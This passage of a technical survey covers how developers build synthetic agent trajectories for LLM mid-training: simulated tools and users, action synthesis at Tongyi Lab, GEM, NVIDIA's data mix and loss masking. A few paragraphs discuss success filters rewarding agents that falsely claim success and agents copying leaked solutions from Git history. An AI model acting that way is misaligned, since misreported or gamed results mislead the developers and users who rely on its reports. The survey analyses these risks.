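A language model simulated the tools to generate the trajectories, because the live services limited the number of calls and were unstable at scale. For each call, the model read the tool's documentation and the history of the simulation, checked the arguments and wrote a realistic response. The resulting trajectories were used in mid-training.

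The virtual-tool pipeline also simulates the user more carefully than the 2025 reports describe. In some tasks, the developers leave one to three necessary details out of the request, so the agent has to ask for them. The model that plays the user receives only the agent's messages, not its reasoning or tool calls, so it can't steer the agent with information a real customer wouldn't have.

The K2-Horizon developers release model checkpoints, pre-training data and code for several of their data pipelines, but their list of released code and data does not include the tool-use pipelines. Outsiders would need to rebuild the virtual tools from the detailed description.

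### Errors that developers have measured or observed

SynthTools (Castellani et al.) provides the best figures on simulator errors. It compares its simulator with 20 tools from ACEBench, a tool-use benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs with known results. The simulator matched the programs on 151 of 161 calls (94%), and on every call for 14 of the tools. Most mismatches were minor, such as checking a user's login before the other parameters rather than after.

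In a separate test on their own tools, 97% of 698 responses were correct. In a larger test, with eight to ten calls per tool and a language model as the judge, 86% were correct. Many of these calls were meant to be difficult, with missing parameters, impossible values or requests that contradicted the stored state.

Small error rates add up over a long trajectory. If each response had an independent 94% chance of being right, only about 61% of trajectories with eight calls, like the one for the defective screens, would have no wrong responses. The real figure could be higher, because the test calls were harder than usual and most of the mismatches were harmless, or lower, because one wrong response can corrupt the state for every later call.

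Castellani and colleagues removed tools that the simulator handled badly, which reduced the collection from 85,447 to 73,883. They found little sign that the remaining tools were unusually simple. The average number of parameters per tool was 5.02 before filtering and 5.13 afterwards, and the mix of parameter types barely changed.

They also tested their judge, which was right about 680 of 698 simulated responses. Half of its 18 errors came from being too strict. But it only had to decide whether one response fitted one call and one tool description. The judges for Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had to assess whole trajectories, and neither developer reports how often its judges were right.

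Computed checks can also reject correct answers. While generating science tasks for K2-Horizon, the developers found that some tasks had the same mistake in the reference solution and the program that checked answers, so the reference solution passed and every correct answer failed. Such mistakes were the leading cause of tasks that wrongly appeared too hard for the agent. To catch them, the developers required an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem.

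Another weakness is that simulated worlds tend to be too simple. If a database has only one customer called Smith, for example, an agent never learns to check which Smith is calling. Developers have observed this problem but not measured it. When K2-Horizon's team asked language models to invent the data behind a workflow, the models wrote simplistic, single-line states, and letting them search the web gave richer results. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that when an agent compiles a database from the web, a single pass often produces a small one with a simple structure, so the pipeline sends the agent back for several more rounds.

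There is some evidence that imperfect simulation still teaches useful skills. Castellani and colleagues mid-trained three small Qwen3 base models on trajectories that the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had generated with their simulated tools. They tested the models on benchmarks that include what they describe as real APIs. On the "live" part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 43.2% to 53.8%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model's rose only from 39.3% to 40.9%.

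This experiment compares mid-training on SynthTools against no further training, so it can't show how much the quality of the simulation mattered. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format of tool calls, which any set of correct examples would have provided. A useful comparison would be to train two copies of the same base model on the same tasks, one with invented tool responses and the other with computed ones.

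### Distortions that remain plausible

The simulator may be too forgiving. In the train example, a language model simulating the tools could lose track of the seat count and wrongly confirm two seats on the 09:10. The conversation would look successful, and a judge without access to the stored state would probably pass it. If this happened often, the trained model could learn to expect bookings to succeed on the first attempt and not check them. K2-Horizon's virtual tools check for missing or made-up arguments and for wrong types, but an invented passenger number of the right type could still get through.

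Random failures could teach an agent a different bad habit, repeating any call that fails. Moonshot's simulator introduces partial failures, which give the agent something to recover from. But if the failures have no cause in the simulated world, repeating the call is often the best response. That works for a temporary network fault, but it's pointless when a train is full, and it could charge a customer twice if the first payment went through.

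Simulated users may be easier for an agent to deal with than real ones. The model playing the user normally starts with a clear goal and may supply every detail as soon as the agent asks. Real users forget things, change their minds and sometimes want something they haven't mentioned. Moonshot's varied personas and K2-Horizon's missing details should reduce some of these differences. The accounts of these pipelines include no comparison of simulated users with real ones, so the size of the problem is unknown.

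Success filters can remove good behaviour along with bad. Suppose both trains to York are full. A good agent would tell the user that it can't make the booking and let them decide what to do. If the rubric requires a booking, the filter would discard this trajectory. It would also discard one in which the agent rightly refused to use someone else's payment card. The remaining training data would contain many examples of agents finishing their tasks and few of agents stopping for a good reason.

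Whether this happened to Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5 depends on how the developers defined success, and neither report includes the rubrics used for these trajectories. A rubric can count a justified refusal as a success, but the tasks may rarely call for one. Castellani and colleagues ensure that every task in SynthTools has a solution, and K2-Horizon's database pipeline discards tasks that no agent can solve. These are sensible ways to remove broken tasks, but they also remove situations where the right answer is that the task can't be done.

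K2-Horizon's developers address part of this problem with a separate abstention dataset. It contains factual questions, including some with no reliable answer, for which the target response is "I don't know". The filter keeps correct answers and abstentions and discards wrong answers. This retains examples of honest uncertainty, but it could also reward a model for abstaining on questions it could have answered. Because the dataset covers factual questions, it does little to show an agent how to report that a booking failed.

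A success filter may even favour false claims of success if the judge relies on the agent's own account. Moonshot's team addressed a similar risk in Kimi K2's RL on following instructions by adding a check for responses that falsely claim to have met the instructions. It doesn't mention such a check in its description of the trajectory filter. K2-Horizon's data from live websites depends even more on self-assessment. The developers kept 45,000 browsing trajectories, about 1.5 billion tokens, in which the model judged its own attempt successful.

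Benchmark scores may not reveal these distortions, because the benchmarks often use the same kind of simulation as the training data. Moonshot's team based its pipeline partly on ACEBench's method of generating data, then reported Kimi K2's score on ACEBench. Fang and colleagues found that their method, applied to tau-bench's domains, produced databases and code very similar to the benchmark's own. They present this as a sign of quality, which it may well be, but it also means that their models trained in environments similar to the test's. A model that relies on patient users and tidy databases could do well on tau-bench, which has both.

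## Generating agent data without calling any tool

Simulated tools are cheaper than live ones, but a model or a program still has to respond to every call. Tongyi Lab generated the mid-training data for AgentFounder without making any new tool calls. Some records stop at the first call, before any response. Others reuse responses from searches that agents had already run.

### The cost of live search

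One way to make trajectories for a search agent is to give a model a question and live search tools and record what it does. Su and colleagues rejected this method for mid-training because search engines and page-reading services charge for each request, and full trajectories take too long to produce in the quantities they needed.

In one run excerpted in the AgentFounder paper, the finished model took 50 steps to answer a single question about an aircraft order. Its context was capped at 128,000 tokens, so each step accounted for at most about 2,600 on average. At that rate, the 300 billion tokens used to train AgentFounder would have required more than 100 million tool calls, and one call can contain several search queries. Other search agents make even more calls per question. *REDSearcher* (Chu, Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built mainly at the Chinese social media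 company Xiaohongshu and Harbin Institute of Technology that averaged about 100 tool calls per attempt before RL and 90 afterwards.

Live services are also unreliable. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists slow responses, failures and inconsistent results, which make it hard to tell whether the agent or the service caused a failed attempt. The web also changes during training, so the same query can return different pages a month later.

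### From documents to a first tool call

Su and colleagues call their main method first-order action synthesis. It starts from text in web pages, Wikipedia, old search results, and trajectories discarded from post-training. This supply keeps growing because agents retrieve new pages when they search during RL.

The researchers rewrite the text as short factual statements and file each one under the entity it concerns. A news item about French tourism, for example, becomes a statement under "France" giving the number of arrivals in June 2025. The collection holds many detailed statements about each entity, with their dates and sources, but unlike a conventional knowledge graph, it doesn't record how entities relate to one another. Many of the facts are recent, so a model is unlikely to know them from pre-training and would normally have to search.

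To write a question, the researchers sample one or more entities and some of their statements. Their worked example uses three statements filed under "Paris":

- The Louvre had 8.7 million visitors in 2024, the year of the Paris Olympics.
- In 2023, during an outbreak of bedbugs, the transport minister summoned transit operators.
- At the 2025 Paris Air Show, Airbus announced orders from several buyers, including 25 firm orders and 25 options from Riyadh Air.

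The resulting question uses none of these names. It describes an aerospace marketplace named after a city with a pyramid-fronted museum, adds clues about the Olympics and a "citywide nuisance", and asks which buyer placed as many firm orders as options. The answer is Riyadh Air, the only buyer in the third statement with equal numbers of each.

Next, a language model analyses the question and writes a first action, which is either a tool call or a direct answer. If it is a tool call, nothing executes it. The 50-step run was an attempt at this same question, and its first step shows what such text looks like. The agent considered Paris, Rio de Janeiro, Beijing and Abu Dhabi as the city, then wrote a search call with four queries about museums with pyramids. A first-order record would end there. In the notation used earlier for a trajectory, with Q as the question, it contains only:

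$$(Q,\ \text{thought}_0,\ \text{action}_0)$$

The researchers write several questions in different styles from the same facts and generate a plan for each question. They originally intended to generate several analyses of each question, but these came out too similar, and the training data would have repeated the same question many times.

Su and colleagues can't check a plan by its results, because the plans are never carried out. But they know which facts each question was built from, so they ask a language model whether the plan would probably lead to those facts. Half the plans were correct before filtering. The filter removed 43.5% of them, and 82% of those left were correct. These figures imply that it kept more than nine in ten of the correct plans and about a fifth of the wrong ones. Su and colleagues don't explain how they determined which plans were correct.

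The most common reason for rejection was inconsistent content, while invalid tools accounted for only 1.2%. The generating model evidently made far more mistakes in choosing what to look for than in the form of its tool calls.

Su and colleagues justify stopping after one step by saying that the quality of the first step correlates strongly with success on the whole task, but they give no figures. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that better first steps cause success, because an easy question tends to produce both a good first step and a correct answer.

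The Paris question also shows how errors can enter at the start. Its clues identify the city but not the year, since the air show is held in odd-numbered years and 2023 fits as well as 2025. In the 50-step run, the agent found a second buyer with the same order numbers, ASL Aviation, which in 2019 ordered ten aircraft and took options on ten more. The agent chose Riyadh Air partly because its order was more recent. It also decided that the nuisance was electric scooters rather than bedbugs, but still reached the expected answer.

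### Reasoning from facts supplied later

A search agent must also draw a conclusion when it has enough information. Su and colleagues produce training text for this in two steps. A model first breaks the question into smaller ones and answers them from memory, guessing where necessary. It then receives the statements on which the question is based, corrects its first attempt and writes a final answer. The researchers keep the reasoning only if the final answer matches the known one.

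They withhold the facts at first because a model given them from the start tends to insert them mechanically into its argument. Starting with a guess makes it consider alternatives. In the printed reasoning for the Paris question, the model compares several cities with well-known museums and several possible nuisances before settling on each clue.

Checking only the final answer leaves room for faulty reasoning. In the printed example, the reasoning is that the question must concern 2025 because the air show takes place in odd-numbered years, but that doesn't follow. The filter can't catch this error because the final answer, Riyadh Air, matches the expected one. The text also presents recent order figures as if the model had just examined them, although it made no search. A model trained on a lot of such text might learn to state facts that it should look up, but Su and colleagues don't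 test for this.

### Old trajectories rewritten as choices

Post-training produces large numbers of trajectories, and developers discard many because the agent failed or the record did not meet their standards. The discarded trajectories still contain real tool responses that the developers have already paid for. Su and colleagues reuse some of this material through what they call higher-order action synthesis.

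They take an existing trajectory and go through it step by step. At each step, a language model reads everything up to that point and writes N alternatives to the agent's original thought and tool call. Nothing executes the alternatives. The researchers shuffle them with the original and note its position in the list. They then write out the whole trajectory as a series of choices:

$$(Q,\ \tilde A_1,\ \text{choice}_1,\ R_1,\ \ldots,\ \tilde A_K,\ \text{choice}_K,\ R_K,\ \text{verdict})$$

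Here K is the number of steps, Ã is the shuffled list of N + 1 options, and R is the tool response from the original run. Each choice is a fixed sentence, "I will choose option" followed by the number of the original action. The verdict is "My decision is Correct" if the original attempt succeeded and "My decision is Incorrect" if it didn't.

In the second step of the 50-step run, for example, the agent searched for the nuisance in Paris, and the results included an article about a ban on rental scooters. A rewritten version might list that search beside two invented alternatives, one about bedbugs and one about orders at the 2025 air show. It would then mark the original search as the chosen one and show the scooter article. Because the run ended with the right answer, the record's last line would be "My decision is Correct", even though this search sent the agent in the wrong direction.

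The label therefore applies to the whole attempt and gives no information about individual choices. Su and colleagues label the whole attempt because they consider scores for single steps too uncertain to train on. But the selected action in this format is always the original one, and nobody knows whether an alternative would have worked better.

In next-token prediction, a model learns each choice from the text before it, but the verdict comes after all the choices. The model therefore learns to repeat the choices in failed trajectories as well as successful ones, unless the developers leave those choices out of the loss. Su and colleagues don't mention doing this. The verdict can still teach the model to recognise whether a finished attempt has gone well. The Tongyi DeepResearch team uses the same method but says it starts from "demonstration trajectories", which may mean it used fewer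 failures.

### Three environments at Tongyi Lab

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* places these methods in a broader plan, which matches the source of tool responses to the stage of training.

| Environment | What follows a tool call | Main weakness | Where the team uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior world | Nothing; the agent relies on knowledge from pre-training | No feedback | Mid-training |
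| Simulated | A response from a local, controlled copy | Limited coverage and differences from reality | Mid-training; trying out RL methods |
| Real | A response from a live service | Cost, changing results and the risks of exploration | Final RL training |

First-order action synthesis falls in the "prior world" category, and the database tools described in the previous section are simulated environments. Higher-order action synthesis fits neither category well, because its tool responses are real but were recorded earlier, so the agent can't try a different action and get a new response.

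For RL, the team built another simulated environment from a 2024 copy of Wikipedia, with local search tools and questions written for it. The team could test changes there quickly and cheaply before moving to the live web. Rewards rose similarly in both environments, which suggests that the training method worked in each, but doesn't show that an agent trained on Wikipedia alone would do equally well on the web. For the live web, the team put a layer of software between the agent and the services. It stores earlier results, retries failed calls and switches to a backup search service when necessary, so the agent's environment is more orderly than the web itself.

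### Many first decisions, no reactions

First-order records train the model on many first decisions. A long trajectory contains only one, while first-order records of the same total length would probably contain dozens, each for a different question. But the first decision is also the simplest, because the agent has only the question to consider.

Most of the work in the 50-step run came after the first call, so a record that ends there can't contain examples of the decisions involved. The agent had to notice when a search returned irrelevant pages. When it found that Avelo Airlines had placed 50 firm orders with 50 purchase rights, it had to decide whether this fitted the other clues. It also had to judge when to stop. At step 49 it wrote that it had enough evidence to answer, but then ran another search.

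Su and colleagues trained one model on 50 billion tokens of first-order data and another on 50 billion tokens that mixed first-order with higher-order data, which includes tool responses. They then fine-tuned both models in the same way. The model trained on first-order data alone scored 4.5 to 7.2 percentage points higher on three benchmarks than a model with no agentic mid-training. Compared with first-order data alone, the mixture gave the same score on BrowseComp, a higher score on its Chinese version (40.1% against 37.0%), and a lower score on GAIA, a test for general assistants (69.9% against 72.8%). The GAIA difference is three questions out of 103. The gain in Chinese may also be noise, because another run that Su and colleagues describe in almost the same terms scored only 34.3%.

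Recorded responses made no clear difference in this experiment, but it was not an ideal test of them. The researchers trained in a single stage, which probably cut off the longest higher-order records. Those records also contain lists of options and a verdict, which first-order data lacks.

Chu and colleagues provide stronger evidence that responses help. They divide mid-training into two phases, the first without interaction and the second with it. The first phase uses sequences of 32,000 tokens and teaches two skills:

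- For what they call grounding, the model receives a query about an entity and a set of documents, some of them irrelevant, and has to extract the facts that the query asks for. They make these exercises from Wikipedia and saved web pages by starting with the facts and writing queries to match.
- For planning, the model separates what it can look up now from what it can only narrow down for later. A language model writes the plans from the network of entities and pages behind each question.

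The grounding exercises cover part of what is missing from first-order records. They train the model to read cluttered text like search results, but the model doesn't choose the search or have to decide what to do next.

The second phase uses sequences of 128,000 tokens and adds complete loops of thought, tool call and response. For general tools, language models generate both the tools and their responses. Chu and colleagues consider this approach too expensive for long searches and too likely to produce errors and contradictions. Instead, they built a local search environment from Wikipedia and web archives and made sure it contained the evidence needed to answer their questions. The agent can run dozens of searches there and receive text from existing documents without incurring fees from an outside service.

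Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the model after each addition to mid-training:

| Benchmark | No mid-training | Grounding added | Planning added | Interaction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 34.7 | 36.6 | 37.0 | 40.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 26.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 38.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.3 | 32.0 | 31.4 | 31.3 |
| GAIA | 77.4 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 79.1 |
| Average | 42.8 | 43.2 | 44.8 | 47.4 |

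The first phase raised the average score by about 1.9 points, and the second raised it by another 2.6. The second gain came entirely from the two BrowseComp tests, while scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, fell slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if practice with responses mainly helped with long searches.

Chu and colleagues credit "real-world action-feedback loops" for the improvement, but the second phase also brought longer sequences and more training, so the experiment can't isolate that cause. The responses in this phase came from language models and a local archive, so if feedback helped, it didn't have to come from live services.

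### Trajectories written from ordinary text

Another approach in 2026 was to have a model write complete trajectories, including the tool responses, from ordinary documents. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Renmin University of China and the Chinese delivery company Meituan observed that instructions and tutorials already describe multi-step procedures. They sampled about 250,000 passages from a large web corpus and found that about 14% contained one.

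The GEM pipeline selects these passages and has a model list the steps and design a tool for each one. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 then writes the entire conversation in one pass, including the user's requests, the agent's calls and the tools' responses. This takes less compute than using separate models to simulate the user, the agent and the tools. A further pass makes the conversation more complicated.

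In one example, the source text describes picture frames and their size limits. The tools derived from it identify a customer, calculate the size of a frame and check it against the limits. A customer asks for a frame for a 50 by 70 cm photograph, with a 3 cm border and non-glare glass. The agent calculates a frame of 56 by 76 cm, but the next tool returns an error because that is too large for non-glare glass, so the agent has to change the plan. The trajectory contains the kind of reaction missing from first-order data, but one model wrote all of it, including the error.

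The model that writes the tool responses can tailor them to the agent's intended next step, and it has no stored data to keep them consistent. Xu and colleagues try to keep the conversations from being too easy by requiring at least three patterns from a list that includes unclear requests, conflicts with the rules and recovery from errors. Their instructions also forbid error messages that tell the agent how to solve the problem. Ordinary code then checks the format of each call, and a language model looks for invented arguments and contradictions. These checks can establish that a conversation is coherent, but not that a real service would have responded the same way.

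Fine-tuning on 10,000 of these trajectories raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score from 28.4% to 44.9% on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Without the pass that adds complications, it reached only 32.5%. That pass raised the average number of tool calls per trajectory from 7.8 to 16.3. Most of this model's gain depended on material that GLM-4.6 added to the original procedures. The pass mattered less for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 18.0% to 26.0% without it and to 30.3% with it.

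GEM can generate data for any activity that people write instructions for, from editing photographs to claiming hospital expenses, but all its tool responses are invented. REDSearcher's long trajectories are limited to search, but their responses come from documents that exist independently of the trajectory. The scores don't show which approach is better for mid-training, because Xu and colleagues tested GEM only in supervised fine-tuning.

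Developers have since combined text-based data with other sources in mid-training. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing trajectories written from text with trajectories from executable environments, and cites correctness and consistent execution as the reasons for including the latter. *MidTool* (2026) turns documents into complete trajectories and into exercises on single skills, such as choosing a tool or filling in its arguments. It also generates data from existing tool descriptions.

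*Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming. It starts with a finished code repository and has language models write the planning and tool use that might have produced it. The paper acknowledges that the generated data contains invented details, but argues that it suits continued pre-training better than SFT because such noise does less harm in larger and more varied datasets. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning results allow a limited comparison. Without the language-model check for invented content, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 2.9 points lower and the 32-billion-parameter model only 0.6 lower, so the extra errors did little harm to the larger model even without a large dataset to dilute them.

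## How trajectories are mixed in and trained on

A developer must decide which trajectories to use, how much other text to mix with them, how long the training sequences should be, which tokens the model learns to predict, and how much each batch changes the model's parameters. Zhipu's one sentence on GLM-4.5's agent trajectories covers almost none of this. The fullest public account is a recipe that NVIDIA published in October 2026. Singhal and colleagues give the size and weight of each part of the mix and test several of their choices. They developed the recipe on Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token, then applied it to Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion and uses 12 billion.

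### Which trajectories

NVIDIA keeps its best trajectories for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It uses the rest in mid-training, including those from older teacher models or on tasks that don't suit post-training. This makes sense if the last examples a model imitates shape its behaviour most. The mid-training set still contains more than a million trajectories from over ten harnesses, with about 30 million tool calls.

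The filters target four problems:

- leaked solutions, which the agent found in the repository's Git history or on the internet instead of working them out
- runs that never finished
- malformed tool calls
- loops in which the agent kept inspecting files without getting anywhere

Filtering removed only 8,935 of the 859,176 trajectories in an early version of the set, or about 1%. Of these, 6,960 were unfinished and 1,959 were loops that ended in failure, leaving 16 removed for all other reasons combined. Leaked solutions may have been rare, or earlier checks may have caught them, but so few removals raise doubts about how sensitive the leak filter was.

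NVIDIA doesn't list failure alone as a reason to remove a trajectory, and some developers keep failed runs deliberately. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes two coding models built on Qwen2.5. Their developers had GLM-4.6 attempt tasks from real repositories up to four times each, producing about 18,500 trajectories that passed all the tests and 55,500 that didn't. They mid-trained on both because they consider failed runs realistic examples of debugging, and they showed the model each successful run three times. They then used the successful runs again in SFT, whereas NVIDIA keeps its mid-training and SFT sets separate.

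Meta mid-trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 3 million agent trajectories without checking whether the agent had succeeded (*CWM*, 2025). The developers wanted the model to learn how a computing environment reacts to commands, including wrong ones. They did remove near-duplicates so that the model wouldn't overfit to repetitive interactions.

If the loss includes the agent's own words, the model may also learn to repeat the mistaken steps, as with the failed trajectories in AgentFounder's data.

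### What goes in with them

NVIDIA's mixture for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning consists mostly of ordinary software-engineering text:

| Source | Share of mixture | Distinct tokens available | Tokens used in a 500B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues and pull requests | 40.8% | 216.9B | 205.2B |
| Whole repositories | 20.0% | 104.1B | 100.7B |
| Replay of pre-training data | 20.0% | About 2.0T | 100.7B |
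| Agent trajectories | 10.0% | 39.4B | 50.3B |
| Other long-context data | 5.0% | 67.4B | 25.2B |
| Edits and commit histories | 3.0% | 16.0B | 15.1B |
| Build and system logs | 1.2% | 6.5B | 6.1B |

Singhal and colleagues chose the natural sources to cover parts of an agent's work. They keep a repository only if at least 20% of its code files import another file in it (10% for Ruby). They place connected files next to each other, so the model has to use code defined far from where it is used. Commit histories give a file's original state and every change in order, and the model must then write the final version. Logs contain the machine's output, which pull requests leave out.

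The trajectories are in a chat format that includes the instructions and tool definitions from their original harness, while the other data keeps its natural form. NVIDIA limits trajectories to 10–15% of the mixture because a larger share would resemble a very long SFT stage, which can reduce what a model later gains from reinforcement learning (RL). Singhal and colleagues base this on other researchers' findings and their own experience, but they don't report a run with a larger share, so the best proportion is unknown. They have since expanded their collection to about 90 billion tokens and plan to use more, because the trajectories accounted for most of the gain after SFT.

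Trajectories with real tool responses make up about 6% of *daVinci-Dev*'s 73.1-billion-token mixture. The rest comes from pull requests, which the developers rearranged to follow an agent's work. Each record gives the relevant files, then a model-written summary of the change, then the edits. The developers call these records "contextually-native trajectories", but they contain no tool responses and so aren't trajectories in the sense used here. They also leave out the search for the relevant files, which the developers identified from the finished change, so an agent trained only on these records would never see a search that led to the wrong file.

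### Why long documents and agent data share a stage

A trajectory can be useless for training if it doesn't fit in one sequence. An agent may read an error message and act on it 60,000 tokens later, and splitting the trajectory into 8,000-token pieces would separate the action from its cause. NVIDIA therefore trains on sequences of 256,000 tokens, though many of its trajectories are much shorter. In the early version of the set, 17% of trajectories had one agent turn, more than half had ten or fewer, and about 14% had more than 50.

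Long sequences take a lot of compute, because the model compares each token with those before it. Developers usually leave them until late in training, so any data that needs the length has to go there too. This is probably why GLM-4.5's developers combined long documents with agent trajectories in one part of mid-training, with sequences of 128,000 tokens, although they give no reason for the pairing. The two kinds of data also complement each other. Trajectories give the model practice in acting on information from much earlier in the sequence, and books or papers keep it from learning that all long texts look like tool logs.

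During pre-training, *GLM-4.5*'s developers let training sequences cut documents at random points, which they consider a useful source of variety. In mid-training, they packed whole documents together to avoid cutting through a chain of reasoning or a repository's code. This would also keep a tool call together with its response.

Singhal and colleagues measured how much agentic mid-training contributes to long-context ability. They used RULER, a set of synthetic tests in which the model has to find and combine information in a long text, and compared three versions of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning:

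| Training after the 8,000-token stage | RULER at 64K | RULER at 128K | RULER at 256K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context stage only | 85.9 | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| Mid-training only | 81.9 | 76.1 | 62.2 |
| Mid-training, then long-context stage | 86.6 | 83.8 | 79.7 |

Mid-training produced some of the same gains as the long-context stage, and combining the two gave the best scores at these lengths. Some of this advantage may come from the 100 billion extra tokens. The order of the stages also matters. NVIDIA mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Super at a context length of 256,000 tokens after the model had already learned to handle a million, and its RULER score at a million tokens fell from 79.9 to 33.0 after 25 billion tokens of training. Training on a further 9 billion tokens of long-context data raised the score to 81.0.

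Code World Model (CWM) trains on sequences of up to 131,000 tokens throughout its 5 trillion tokens of mid-training, because about 30% of the documents are longer than 65,000 tokens. It has no separate long-context stage.

### Trajectories as long-context exercises

*TrajLong* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), mainly from Tencent and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), turns the trajectories themselves into long-context exercises. It starts from the observation that an agent's history is full of material that is easy to confuse. Several search results cover the same topic, related facts are many steps apart, and a file changes so often that most of what the agent has read about it is out of date.

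They create three kinds of exercise from these difficulties:

- In retrieval exercises, the model has to reproduce one particular passage from the trajectory. Other passages from the same search serve as distractors, so recognising the topic isn't enough.
- In multi-document questions, the model has to count, compare or combine facts from files, web pages and program output that the agent saw at different times.
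- In state-tracking exercises, the model has to work out what a file contained at a given point, or which operation introduced or removed a certain fragment.

For state tracking, the pipeline starts from a complete copy of the file and applies the agent's successful edits one by one:

$$s_t=U(s_{t-1},e_t)$$

Here s is the content of the file, e is an edit and U is the operation of applying it. Applying the edits gives a correct answer without relying on a model's judgement. For example, if an agent wrote a settings file and changed it four times, the model might have to reproduce the file as it was after the third change. The exercise ends before the agent next reads the file, so that the model can't copy the answer.

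Peng and colleagues mid-trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 10 billion tokens of these exercises and 30 billion of general text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it. It solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. A version that used the original trajectories for those 10 billion tokens solved 53.6%, and one with no mid-training solved 42.1%. On CorpusQA, a long-context test, the three versions scored 63.8, 61.8 and 55.9 respectively. Reorganising the trajectories improved both scores, but its effect on coding was small compared with that of mid-training itself.

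The evidence that long-context skill and agent skill share a basis is also fairly thin. Peng and colleagues report, as an exploratory finding, that across four versions of the model, larger gains on a retrieval test went with larger gains on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (rank correlation 1.00). With only four versions, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

### Which tokens count in the loss

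Most of a trajectory is usually text that the agent read rather than wrote. Developers therefore have to decide whether the model should learn to predict all of it. Peng and colleagues make this choice explicit by adding a mask to the average over scored tokens introduced earlier. Their loss amounts to:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{m_1\ell_1+m_2\ell_2+\cdots+m_L\ell_L}{m_1+m_2+\cdots+m_L},\qquad \ell_i=-\log P_\theta(\text{token}_i\mid\text{earlier tokens})$$

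- L is the length of the record in tokens.
- ℓ_i is the penalty for token i. It grows as the probability that the model, with parameters θ, gave to that token falls.
- m_i is the mask. It is 1 if token i counts and 0 if it doesn't.

A token with m_i = 0 stays in the context and can influence later predictions, but the model is not trained to predict it. Unmasked training sets m_i to 1 for every token, while masked training on trajectories normally sets it to 1 only for the agent's reasoning, tool calls and messages.

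Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on invoices dated 29 February. The agent searches for the date function, opens the file, runs the tests, changes a line, runs the tests again and reports that the bug is fixed. The whole record has 10,000 tokens, 1,500 of them the agent's own:

| Part of the record | Tokens | Share of scored tokens, unmasked | Share of scored tokens, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
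| System prompt, tool definitions and bug report | 1,500 | 15% | 0% |
| Search results and file contents | 4,500 | 45% | 0% |
| Output of the two test runs | 2,500 | 25% | 0% |
| The agent's reasoning, calls and messages | 1,500 | 15% | 100% |

Masked training teaches the model to look for the function before editing, choose this file, write this change and rerun the tests afterwards. The model still uses the file and the test output to predict these actions.

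Unmasked training teaches the same actions, but they make up only 15% of the scored tokens. The model also learns to predict what the search returns, what the file contains and which tests fail. Some of these predictions could make it better at programming. For instance, predicting that the leap-year test will pass after the edit requires some understanding of what the code does. The model learns little from predicting how many milliseconds the tests took or what is in a file it has never seen.

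Token shares can exaggerate the difference. The second test run prints almost the same text as the first, so the model can predict most of it by copying. Tokens it already predicts well have little effect on training.

Agent trajectories make up 10% of the tokens in NVIDIA's recipe, but masking makes them a smaller share of the tokens the model learns to predict. If the invented record were typical, the 50.3 billion tokens of trajectories would contain only about 7.5 billion scored tokens. Singhal and colleagues don't give the real figure for trajectories, but they do for their edits and commit histories, where about 60% of the tokens are scored. The masked tokens there include commit hashes, authors' names and dates, which a model has no reason to imitate.

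### The disagreement over tool responses

Singhal and colleagues mid-trained Nemotron 3.5 Lightning twice on the same 100 billion tokens, once with tool responses included in the loss and once with them masked, then gave both models the same SFT. The model trained with masking solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt, compared with 27.5% for the model trained without it. With three attempts, the models solved 53.0% and 41.6%, respectively. The researchers suggest that tool responses are long and noisy, and that learning to predict them may take capacity away from learning to act.

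*Code World Model* trained on both the agent's actions and the environment's responses in each trajectory, to teach the model how environments respond ("world modelling"). It left a random half of the tool responses out of the loss because they weren't very varied. *daVinci-Dev* applied no loss mask in mid-training, then masked user and tool tokens in SFT.

Neither team compared its approach with a masked version, so their results don't contradict NVIDIA's. They show that training on tool responses can produce a working agent. The 72-billion-parameter daVinci-Dev model solved 47.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after mid-training on unmasked trajectories alone, before any SFT.

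An experiment in *CWM* offers some evidence on whether learning to predict an environment helps an agent. Besides agent trajectories, the developers collected records of Python programs running line by line, with the value of each variable after every step. Predicting these values is world modelling in an almost pure form. They added the data to the mid-training of a model with 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned it:

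| Mid-training data | Predicting a program's output (CruxEval) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 44.6 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and Python execution records | 73.9 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, execution records and agent trajectories | 74.5 | 22.1% |

The execution records made the model far better at predicting a program's output but no better at fixing software, whereas the agent trajectories did help it fix software. Because the trajectories contain both actions and responses, the experiment can't separate their effects, but the result gives little support to the idea that better prediction automatically leads to better action.

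Peng and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training on trajectories and found no sign of NVIDIA's ten-point gap. Their model solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks after unmasked training and 53.2% after masked training. Unmasked training was about two points better on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, and masked training was 1.3 points better on FSC-V2, a search benchmark.

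The number of trajectory tokens doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both experiments used roughly 10 billion. Trajectories made up a quarter of Peng and colleagues' mixture and only about a tenth of NVIDIA's, so if too much trajectory data were the problem, Peng and colleagues should have seen more damage.

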